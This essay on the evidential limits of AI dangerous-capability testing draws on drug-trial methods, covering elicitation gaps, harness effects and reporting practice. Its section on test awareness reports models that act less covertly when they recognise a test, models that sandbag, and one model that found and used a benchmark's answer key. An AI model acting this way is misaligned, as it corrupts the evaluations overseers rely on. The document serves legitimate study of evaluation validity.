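Medical researchers face the same problem in non-inferiority trials, which try to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. They usually run these trials when an effective treatment exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The sponsor first sets a margin, the largest loss of benefit it will accept. If the standard antibiotic cures 80% of patients and the margin is ten percentage points, the trial succeeds when its 95% confidence interval rules out a cure rate ten or more points lower for the new drug.

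Mistakes in a non-inferiority trial tend to help the sponsor. Schumi and Wittes (2011) write in *Through the looking glass* that such trials "tend to reward the careless". They imagine a trial with randomisation so flawed that half of each group gets the new drug and half gets the old one. The two groups will have about the same results, whatever the drugs do. That would make a trial fail if the sponsor wanted to show that its drug was better, but a non-inferiority trial would very probably succeed. Smaller errors, such as including patients who skip their tablets or never had the disease, push the result in the same direction.

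ICH E10, the international guidance on choosing control groups (published in the United States as the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*, 2001), says that sponsors who want to show a difference have a strong reason to run a clean trial, because most errors hide differences. Sponsors who want to show no difference may have "a much weaker stimulus" to do so. An AI developer that hopes its model will fail a dangerous-capability test is in the same position as these sponsors.

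ICH E10 uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial that finds a difference has shown this ability. If two drugs produce the same results, either both worked or neither did, so the trial hasn't shown that it could detect an ineffective drug. For depression, anxiety, angina, seasonal allergies and some other conditions, even well-run trials don't reliably show that drugs known to work are better than a placebo.

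One remedy is to give one group the new drug, another a placebo and a third a drug known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the new drug probably doesn't work. If neither beats the placebo, the trial couldn't detect an effective drug and provides little evidence about the new one. Without a placebo group, sponsors have to rely on earlier trials of the same design that reliably detected the known drug's effect, and show that they ran the new trial in the same way.

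US regulators also expect sponsors to address this in writing. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) quotes a 1985 federal rule under which the report of a trial meant to show that two drugs are similar should "assess the ability of the study to have detected a difference". The summaries that California and New York require of large AI developers include nothing like this.

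Drug sponsors also hope for a negative finding when they look for side effects. To show that a drug doesn't cause a particular harm, researchers need to know that they would have seen the harm if it had. ICH E10 therefore says that such a study should ordinarily include a positive control, meaning a treatment known to cause the harm. To show that a new drug doesn't disturb the heart's rhythm, for example, a company can give another group a drug known to disturb it slightly and check that the instruments detect the change.

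Schumi and Wittes describe a further problem called biocreep. If drug B is slightly worse than drug A, and drug C is slightly worse than drug B, B and C can each pass a non-inferiority trial, and after enough rounds the latest drug may be no better than a placebo. AI developers run a similar risk if they argue that a new model is safe to release because it is only slightly more capable than one already on sale, since many small increases can add up to a large one.

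### Thirty failures in a row

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 30 times and fails every time. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)^30. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

A model that succeeds 9.5% of the time would still fail all 30 attempts in one assessment out of twenty. Someone who tries 20 times at that success rate has about an 86% chance (1 − 0.905^20) of succeeding at least once.

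| Attempts, all failures | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

These figures are worst cases. The 30 failures leave open a risk as high as 86%, but the model's real success rate may be zero. In the worst case, the attacker's chance of success depends only on the ratio of the attacker's attempts to the tester's. An attacker who tries *k* times after *n* failed tests succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*), so one who tries as often as the tester did has a 95% chance. To keep a 20-attempt attacker's worst-case chance below 10%, the tester needs about 570 failures and no successes.

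Doctors use the same calculation for rare side effects. If none of the 1,000 patients in a trial develops liver failure, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 cases if a million people took the drug. Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that early drug approvals treated the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, led regulators to require trials large enough to support sponsors' claims. The harms table in a trial's registry entry has the same limit, since it can only list events that happened to someone in the trial.

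The calculation for the model assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. A well-equipped attacker can break both assumptions. If one fault, such as a tool that returned garbled output, spoiled every attempt, then 30 failures provide little more evidence than one. An attacker who finds the fault can fix it, and one who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try.

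It also assumes that the attacker uses the tester's method. The 30 failures put an upper limit on *s(m₀)*, the success rate under that method, but not on *s(m)* for an attacker with a better prompt, more computing time or the means to train the model further.

Kaur calculates how much a clean test result should lower the odds that a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate rather than at half that rate. The calculation assumes a test of 520 prompts, the size of a public collection called AdvBench, in which none produces a harmful answer. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the odds fall by a factor of about 14. If it is 1 in 1,000, they fall by only about a quarter, and at 1 in 10,000 they hardly change.

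A clean result is therefore strong evidence about common harms. A tester would need far more attempts to get equally strong evidence about rare ones, and at some point the number becomes impractical. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 independent attempts couldn't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody has measured the real rates for help with biological or chemical weapons well enough to say whether they are that low, and Kaur doesn't claim that they are.

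### The same model on two test harnesses

Elicitation can change a result far more than sampling error does. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to danger. It is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, the foundation that runs it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that passes each game to the model and returns its moves. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to fit.

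According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The developers' setting for how much the model reasons before acting made a large difference with one harness and almost none with the other.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
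| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

ARC Prize considers both scores valid. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. In a dangerous-capability assessment the higher score matters more, because attackers will use whatever works best. If the games had tested hacking skill and the developer had set an alarm threshold of 80%, it could have run the Standard harness and truthfully reported that the model was below the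 threshold.

Readers also need to know the test conditions to compare results. In its launch coverage, TNW compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses.

OpenAI had already investigated that earlier model's low score. It writes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was "puzzled" because the same model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. The two settings were the ones the Provider Adapter now uses. OpenAI had a good reason to look for a flaw in the test set-up, since the score made its product look weak. A developer whose model scores low on a test of weapons knowledge has much less reason to be puzzled, and outsiders can't see whether anyone went back to check the settings.

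The best-documented example from a test of dangerous capabilities is older. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 test suite measured how often models could exploit buffer overflows, memory errors that can let an attacker run their own code. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of them. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning tools and a step-by-step way of working through the problem. It exploited 71% with a single attempt at each and 100% with several.

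Stein-Perlman (2025) appears to describe the same case in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, writing that better elicitation raised the score on one set of Meta's cyber tests from 5% to 100%. He adds that the model didn't have dangerous cyber capabilities. Meta's conclusion was therefore right, but its test results were not good evidence for it.

He also gives examples of smaller choices with large effects. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, allowing one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. On part of RE-Bench, another set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. Anthropic noted that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman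 calls these examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how often developers elicit too little.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites METR's finding that, on certain agent tasks, results varied much more with elicitation than with model version. It concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities, made without describing how testers elicited them, is really a claim about a test set-up.

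### When the test itself changes the behaviour

Patients in a clinical trial can feel better simply because they believe they are getting a new treatment, so researchers try to keep them from knowing which treatment they have. The tablet itself does the same thing inside the trial and outside it, but an AI model can behave differently when it is being tested.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced models can often do this, and that test results are no longer valid if the models then behave differently than in ordinary use. A model might recognise a test from a question's polished wording, unusually convenient tools, or a file that no real company would leave in plain view.

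*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects Anthropic's published figures on its own models. By reading a model's internal state, Anthropic found signs that it had recognised a test in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was under 1%. Models put this recognition into words less often, for example in about 9% of transcripts from one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7. These rates come from different tests and can't be compared directly, but testers who read only what a model writes will probably miss some cases.

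Vishwarupe and colleagues report that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. The two organisations trained models to take fewer covert actions. The training worked, but it also made the models more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

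The experiment measured what models choose to do, whereas dangerous-capability assessments measure what they can do, so it doesn't show that any model has hidden its skill in a test of weapons knowledge. The worry for capability tests is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Kaur cites research showing that models can underperform strategically on tests they detect. If a model did this, a single decision to underperform would determine the outcome of all 30 attempts, so the tester would have much less evidence than the calculation for independent attempts suggests.

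Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was probably being tested on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, then found the answer key and used it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example of a false claim that a test seems to support. A developer claims that its model schemes in at most 10% of cases, and its test finds 5%. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%. They also prove that an average score can't reveal such a gap, however many runs a tester adds. The tester has to compare test-like conditions with conditions that resemble ordinary use. This problem may undermine a claim that a model can't do something or does it only rarely, but not a claim that it *can* do something under the conditions observed, because the tester has seen it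 happen.

It isn't yet clear how widespread the effect is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open-weight models and concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless testers specify which kind of awareness they measured. Li and colleagues have built a tool that estimates both how well a model recognises tests and how recognisable a particular test is. Testers could publish the second estimate alongside a negative finding, which is stronger evidence when models can't easily tell the test from ordinary use.

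### What testers have to assume

To get from "the model failed our tests" to "the model is not dangerous", a developer has to rely on assumptions that the tests don't check. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out to list them. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. They describe the usual procedure as follows. Testers think of ways in which a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for each of them, try to make the model perform those tasks, and act if it succeeds. For an existing model, a negative finding then depends on three assumptions:

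- *Comprehensive threat modelling.* The testers have thought of every way of causing harm that an attacker, or the model itself, could find.
- *Proxy task validity.* A model that fails the proxy task must also be unable to do the dangerous one. If a practice network tests only whether a model can exploit software flaws, a model that fails could still help an attacker trick an employee into giving away a password.
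- *Adequate elicitation.* The testers have drawn out enough of what the model can do.

Medical researchers sometimes make a version of the second assumption. They may measure blood pressure instead of strokes because it is quicker, which is sound only if changes in blood pressure predict strokes in the patients concerned.

Developers also use their tests to predict what the next model will be able to do, and Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions behind these predictions. Developers often look for precursor capabilities, simpler skills that they expect to see before a dangerous one. They have to assume, among other things, that the dangerous skill requires the precursor, and that the gap between the two is large enough for testers to notice the precursor in time. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify either assumption.

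Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about human misuse of an existing model. Testers there must meet a clear standard, being better than the likely attackers at getting dangerous help from the model. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training and the ability to train the model further on the dangerous task. But these advantages disappear if the developer releases the model's weights or someone steals them. The standard is higher for a model that might act against its operators, because testers would have to get close to the limit of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to show that testers have done this.

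Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, unless publication would itself be dangerous. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if they found them inadequate. Others can accept the list of assumptions without agreeing that development should stop. A drug regulator doesn't halt all research because a trial lacked assay sensitivity, but it doesn't accept the trial as evidence either. Barnett and Thiergart likewise say that testers should run evaluations even if they can't justify the assumptions, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that the model is safe.

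Stein-Perlman examined reports from the first half of 2025, and his main complaint is that developers don't explain why their results imply safety. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but had not yet reached that point. It reported four biology tests. Its o3 model did so well on one that the test was nearly useless for telling strong models apart, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why it concluded that the model was still below its threshold, or what result would have changed that conclusion.

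Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its decision depended on.

A developer could defend these conclusions by arguing that written tests exaggerate the danger. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and Hong and colleagues' human uplift trial from the same year found no sign that AI helped novices on its primary outcome, although it had too few successes to rule out a large effect. This argument may well be the right explanation for the gap between high scores and low assessed risk, but the developer has to make it in its report, where others can check it. Even if high scores on a test wouldn't show danger, low scores can be reassuring, but only if the developer shows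 that a dangerous model would have to pass the test.

### Reporting effort, budget and positive controls

Negative findings can still be useful evidence. Kaur's calculations show that their strength depends on how likely the testing procedure is to find something when the model is dangerous and how likely it is to do so when the model is acceptable. In Kaur's example, a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. To get the same evidence from a fixed list of prompts, with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 in the dangerous model and half that in the acceptable one, a tester would need about 4,400 prompts. If a procedure succeeded 90% of the time against both types of model, its failure would leave the odds unchanged.

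Testers can't measure how often their test detects a dangerous capability by using only the model they are assessing, since they don't know whether it has one. They need a positive control, as researchers do when they look for a side effect. This can be an older model on which another team has already demonstrated the skill. For example, a team testing a new model on the CyberSecEval 2 buffer overflows can first try its set-up on GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4 Turbo exploits 5% of them instead of nearly all, the set-up is weak, and a low score for the new model is very little evidence that it lacks the skill. Another option is to train a copy of the new model to have a harmless skill and conceal it, then ask testers who don't know how it was concealed to find it.

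Suppose that before the assessment someone thinks there is a one in five chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the model has a dangerous capability. A team then reports a negative finding. In controls, the same team found the capability in nine out of ten models that had it, and wrongly reported it in one out of ten that didn't. The odds fall to 1 to 36, a chance of just under 3%. If the team had found the capability in only three out of ten models that had it, with the same rate of false positives, the same negative finding would leave the chance at about 16%.

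Controls have limits too. Ten is a small sample, and a team that succeeds nine times might have a true success rate as low as 56%. A skill that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose in training. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that training a model to show a skill requires examples of it, so this method can't reveal abilities that no human has. For the worst outcomes, AI testers also lack the historical evidence that ICH E10 lets sponsors rely on, because there is no record of similar tests correctly identifying models that went on to cause a catastrophe.

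Human uplift trials can use the medical remedy almost unchanged. In Hong and colleagues' trial, few people in either group completed the core tasks. This could mean that AI gave little help, or that eight weeks was too short for almost any novice, however good the help. A third group with an experienced laboratory tutor would have shown which. If the tutored group had done much better, readers would know that the trial could detect useful help, and the AI result would be more reassuring. If the tutored group had also failed, readers would know that the trial couldn't settle the matter. But a third group costs money and needs more participants, and the trial was already too small.

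The effort and budget behind a test matter because attackers can also spend time and money. If a model report gives the number of attempts, the tools, the computing time and any further training, a reader can calculate the limits in the table above and judge whether a likely attacker could do more.

Some developers have begun to address this in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework at 75% on whether its elicitation matched what attackers could do. The developer had committed to using further training, better prompts and multi-agent set-ups, and to scaling up its results to the resources of the attackers it had in mind. The framework lost marks because the developer hadn't stated what resources it assumed those attackers had, or how much computing it would spend on further training.

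If a report states the testers' skill, time, model access and computing budget, a negative finding supports a limited claim, for example that a skilled team failed to get working help with a particular task after a month with $100,000 of computing and a version of the model without safety training. Whether that is reassuring depends on the attacker. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state with its own specialists, whose abilities are mostly secret.

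## What exactly was tested, and how long the finding holds

A testing team can state its budget and run a positive control but still leave readers unsure what it tested. This is because an AI model's name covers a changing set of products, while a drug's name refers to something much more stable.

FDA approval of a drug covers one substance in a particular form and strength, along with the way the company makes it. Under 21 CFR 314.70, the federal rule on changes to approved drugs, the company needs permission before it sells a version with a major change, one with substantial potential to harm the drug's quality or strength. For most moderate changes, it must tell the agency 30 days before shipping. It can list minor changes in its annual report.

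A company that changes a tablet's formula can often run a bioequivalence study instead of repeating its large trials. A few dozen volunteers take the old and new versions, and researchers measure the drug's peak concentration in the blood and total exposure over time. The new version passes if, for both measures, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of new to old lies between 80% and 125%. The old trials then apply to the new tablet, which is one reason doctors can still rely on a trial from the 1990s.

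An AI developer saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. It can release one, keep training, and later put a newer one behind the same name. One customer may chat with a checkpoint while another connects the same checkpoint to a command line and lets it work for hours. The developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate classifiers that block them, and can tighten or loosen these at any time. The tested product is therefore a checkpoint with the tools, settings and safeguards it had during the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games, a difference due entirely to tools and settings.

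### With safeguards and without

Suppose a tester asks the public version of a model for help with a pathogen, and it refuses every time. The model scores zero, but the score doesn't measure whether it could have helped. A developer who reports this result as a missing capability has mistaken refusal for inability.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report two sets of results. The first is for a version that refuses nothing, and it estimates what someone could do after getting past the safeguards. Someone could get past them by using jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), retraining the model through a service the developer sells, or stealing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough hardware can run). The second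 is for the version that customers use, and it tests whether the safeguards hold.

Neither result gives the true level of danger. Testers may not draw out everything that the unprotected version can do, and next month's jailbreak may defeat safeguards that held this month. But the combination supports decisions that neither result supports alone:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows, according to Bowen and colleagues |
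|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Model consistently refuses | Probably safe to offer online or release for download |
| No dangerous capability found | Model often complies | May be safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous capability found | Model consistently refuses | May be safe to offer online with restrictions, but not to release for download |
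| Dangerous capability found | Model often complies | Unsafe to deploy in any form until the safeguards improve |

A reader who sees only the results with safeguards can't tell the first row from the third, so she doesn't know whether a stolen copy would matter. If she sees only the results without safeguards, she can't tell the third row from the fourth.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, the same researchers tried this on four models. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they used a public set of chemistry questions that are too mild to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70 to 75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with about half of them, and each of the other models with fewer than 15%.

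o1 and GPT-4o look equally worrying when compared only on knowledge, and o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look equally safe when compared only on refusals, although a stolen copy of o1 would provide much more chemistry knowledge than a stolen copy of Gemini. The researchers present this as a demonstration with arbitrary thresholds, and a chemistry quiz is a poor measure of the ability to help make a weapon.

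When Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers in early 2025, few reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for o1. Anthropic reported on "low-refusal" versions of its models without saying how often those still refused. Google reported only on the protected version of Gemini 1.5, and Meta tested models "without guardrails" that still refused some requests. Independent testers mostly had access only to the public versions. Practice may have improved since then, and Hong and colleagues ran mid-2025 models without safety classifiers in their biology trial. But California does not require developers to state in their mandatory summaries whether the safeguards were on. The second draft of the EU's code of practice would have required providers to compare a model's assessed risk with and without safeguards, though Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might drop this.

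Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, so no version exists from before the safeguards were added. They have to build a version without safeguards for the test, and no customer will ever use it.

Drug companies sometimes run similar tests. Some opioid tablets are made hard to crush so that people can't easily snort or inject them. The FDA's 2015 guidance on these products asks companies to try to defeat the protection by crushing, dissolving and extracting the drug, and to find out how much of it a user would get. The agency wants results for the tablet both as sold and after tampering, for the same reason that Bowen and colleagues want two results for a model.

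### The same name a month later

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. A model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

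The UK AI Security Institute then tested a newer checkpoint with the same name. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* puts this second result about a month after the model's launch.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good, luck alone would produce a difference of at least this size about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The change also matters less to an attacker who can try several times. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success was about 83% with the older checkpoint (1 − 0.7^5) and 99% with the newer one. The first report had already shown that the model could succeed at the task.

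A second simulation gives a better example of a finding that expired. The older checkpoint couldn't complete Cooling Tower, an attack on a network that includes industrial control systems. The newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had. Anyone who had relied on "Claude Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" would have been wrong about a month later, even though the model's name hadn't changed. The institute had noted that the original failure didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

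Both simulations leave out active defenders and don't penalize the model for setting off alarms, so neither result shows what would happen against a well-defended company. The institute concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what the best AI can do. Readers can't tell which of the two sets of results applies if a report gives only the model's name.

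### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a single index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led longest of the 17, at 98 days. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so a stricter rule would give somewhat longer leads.

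A trial sponsor has a year to publish results. If an AI developer also took a year, about seven new leaders could have appeared in the meantime. The UK institute measures hacking ability using time horizons, a method METR also uses, but for an 80% success rate. In February 2026, it estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in a year. Its earlier estimate of 8 months would mean nearly threefold growth. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though the institute can't yet say whether they mark a lasting change.

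The seven-week figure measures how quickly a report on the best available model becomes a report on an ordinary one. A finding about a particular model can stay true for longer, because the model keeps its abilities after a competitor takes the lead, and people may use it for another year. A one-year deadline would still be too slow for judging a release. California and New York avoided the problem by making the report due when the developer deploys the model.

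### How far behind published research runs

Academic papers show what happens when findings about AI do go through a slow publication process. For *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, for work on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 112,303 records. From these, an AI model selected 18,574 papers that test at least one named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding.

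For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor took the most capable model tested and subtracted its score on Epoch AI's index from that of the best model publicly available on the day of testing. Of the 4,757 papers whose full text they could search for a date, only 877 (18%) gave the day of testing. For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or when the model came out if that was later.

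Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap amounts to roughly nine months at that pace. The gap also widened by 4.07 points with each year of publication. In the first quarter of 2026, researchers still tested GPT-4o, released in May 2024, more often than any other model.

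The size of the gap depends heavily on the 180-day assumption. The median gap is 14.84 points if testing took place on the day of publication and 3.83 if it took place a year earlier. In the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with an index score, the median is 3.52, or about three months of progress at the current rate. Those papers may not be typical, since they may come from more careful researchers. The direction of the gap is more reliable, because the median stayed positive under every assumption the team tried.

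Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered a prediction that papers with negative conclusions about AI would test models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. They found no such pattern. The difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20. The audit therefore doesn't support the popular complaint that researchers who find AI lacking have tested older models than everyone else.

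Gringras and Salahshoor found that researchers often leave out details that later readers need. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21% said in the full text whether the mode was on. They estimate that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. They think most of this could be fixed with two sentences in the methods section that give the exact model version, the kind of claim the paper makes, and whether reasoning was on.

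Few of these papers concern weapons or cyberattacks, and the audit doesn't show that newer models would have reversed any of their conclusions. A developer testing its own unreleased model also has no reason to be nine months behind. But its report will stay online long after the model has changed, and anyone who reads it then will need the same details.

### When a changed model needs a new report

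California requires a new transparency report for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), but the law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so there may be no written criterion for them. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law also doesn't define the "material modification" that obliges a developer to republish its framework. The California Department of Technology annually reviews the definitions that set the law's scope, according to the National Law Review, so the state may eventually settle some of these questions.

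The two Mythos checkpoints show why the definition matters. If a developer offered customers a newer checkpoint that could complete an attack the old one couldn't, a criterion based on capability would require a new report. One based on the amount of extra training might not, and one based on the product's name would not. Giving the new checkpoint to a testing body would not trigger the duty to report under any of these criteria, because "deploying" excludes access mainly for development or evaluation, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains.

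Other changes leave the checkpoint unchanged. A developer might give an old model better tools, let it work ten times as long on each task, or loosen a classifier that customers find annoying. Each change could make the model more useful to an attacker, but none counts as modifying the model if the developer takes "model" to mean the weights.

Drug regulation suggests a middle way between a full new assessment for every change and none at all. A developer could run a short, fixed set of tests on each new version, as a company runs a bioequivalence study, and repeat the full assessment only if the scores moved by more than a stated margin. It should compare each version with the last one it fully assessed, not with the one just before. Otherwise many small gains could add up unnoticed, as small losses do in biocreep. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked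 this way, calling for a comprehensive assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one comprehensively assessed, or once six months' worth of improvements in training and elicitation had accumulated.

A bioequivalence study works because the amount of a drug in the blood is a good guide to what the drug will do. Nobody has shown that a quick set of tests predicts what a skilled team could get from a model after a month of work. A stable score on those tests would be some evidence that the old report still holds, but weaker evidence than a drug company gets from a bioequivalence study.

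### What old findings are still good for

Because a model can change within a month and lose its lead in seven weeks, negative findings about old models are mostly worthless. A new checkpoint or a better method can overturn them at any time. Positive findings mostly keep their value, since a model that has completed an attack can complete it again for as long as someone can run it.

Measuring a trend also requires old findings. All but the newest points on the UK institute's curve belong to models that others have overtaken. To keep the points comparable, the institute limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within the limit, and the sixth every time without it. When the institute removes the limit, success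 rates are so high that it can't calculate a time horizon. As with ARC Prize's two harnesses, a fixed test is needed to compare models, but the strongest available test is needed to judge danger. A developer that wants its reports to serve both purposes has to run both tests and label each one.

A positive finding also suggests a rough minimum for what the developer's next model can do, since a new flagship usually does at least as well as the old one. If a model already helps with a step in making a weapon, its successor's testers should expect the same and explain the result if they don't see it. But newer models sometimes do no better, or do worse. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.1 scored 149.84, almost the same as the older GPT-5's 150.00, and the cheaper GPT-5 nano scored 140.85, well below OpenAI's earlier o3. A successor might also be less capable in a dangerous area if the developer filters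 that material out of the training data. Safeguards don't carry over, so a successor may refuse more or less than its predecessor.

For open-weight models, which anyone can download, old findings stay current much longer. The developer can't recall the copies or force their owners to update them. Users can also train away the refusals, so the result without safeguards is the one that matters in the long run. Findings about closed models may also help people prepare for downloadable ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.72 on the index in June 2026, about the same as GPT-5, which had come out ten months earlier. The index measures general ability, so similar scores don't prove that the two models are equally dangerous. But a good report on GPT-5 would have been useful to someone worried about what people could download in the summer of 2026.

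### Monitoring after approval

Drug regulators don't expect a finding to last forever either. Companies must tell the FDA within 15 days of learning of a serious and unexpected side effect. They also file safety reports every quarter for three years after approval and every year after that, and the FDA can order further trials of a drug already on sale. Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999. Five years later, a company trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as in the placebo group. Merck withdrew the drug because of this new evidence, although the tablet itself had not changed.

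People can also learn more about an AI model while the model itself stays the same, because testers and attackers find better methods. California's law sets a reporting deadline like the one for drugs. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries after a theft of the weights or a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test. A researcher's discovery that a model can do far more than its report claimed isn't an incident. But a drug company would have to include significant new safety information in its annual report to the FDA even if nobody had been hurt.

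The EU's code of practice comes closer to the drug rules. Signatories must update a model report when they have good reason to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools or better evaluation methods. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

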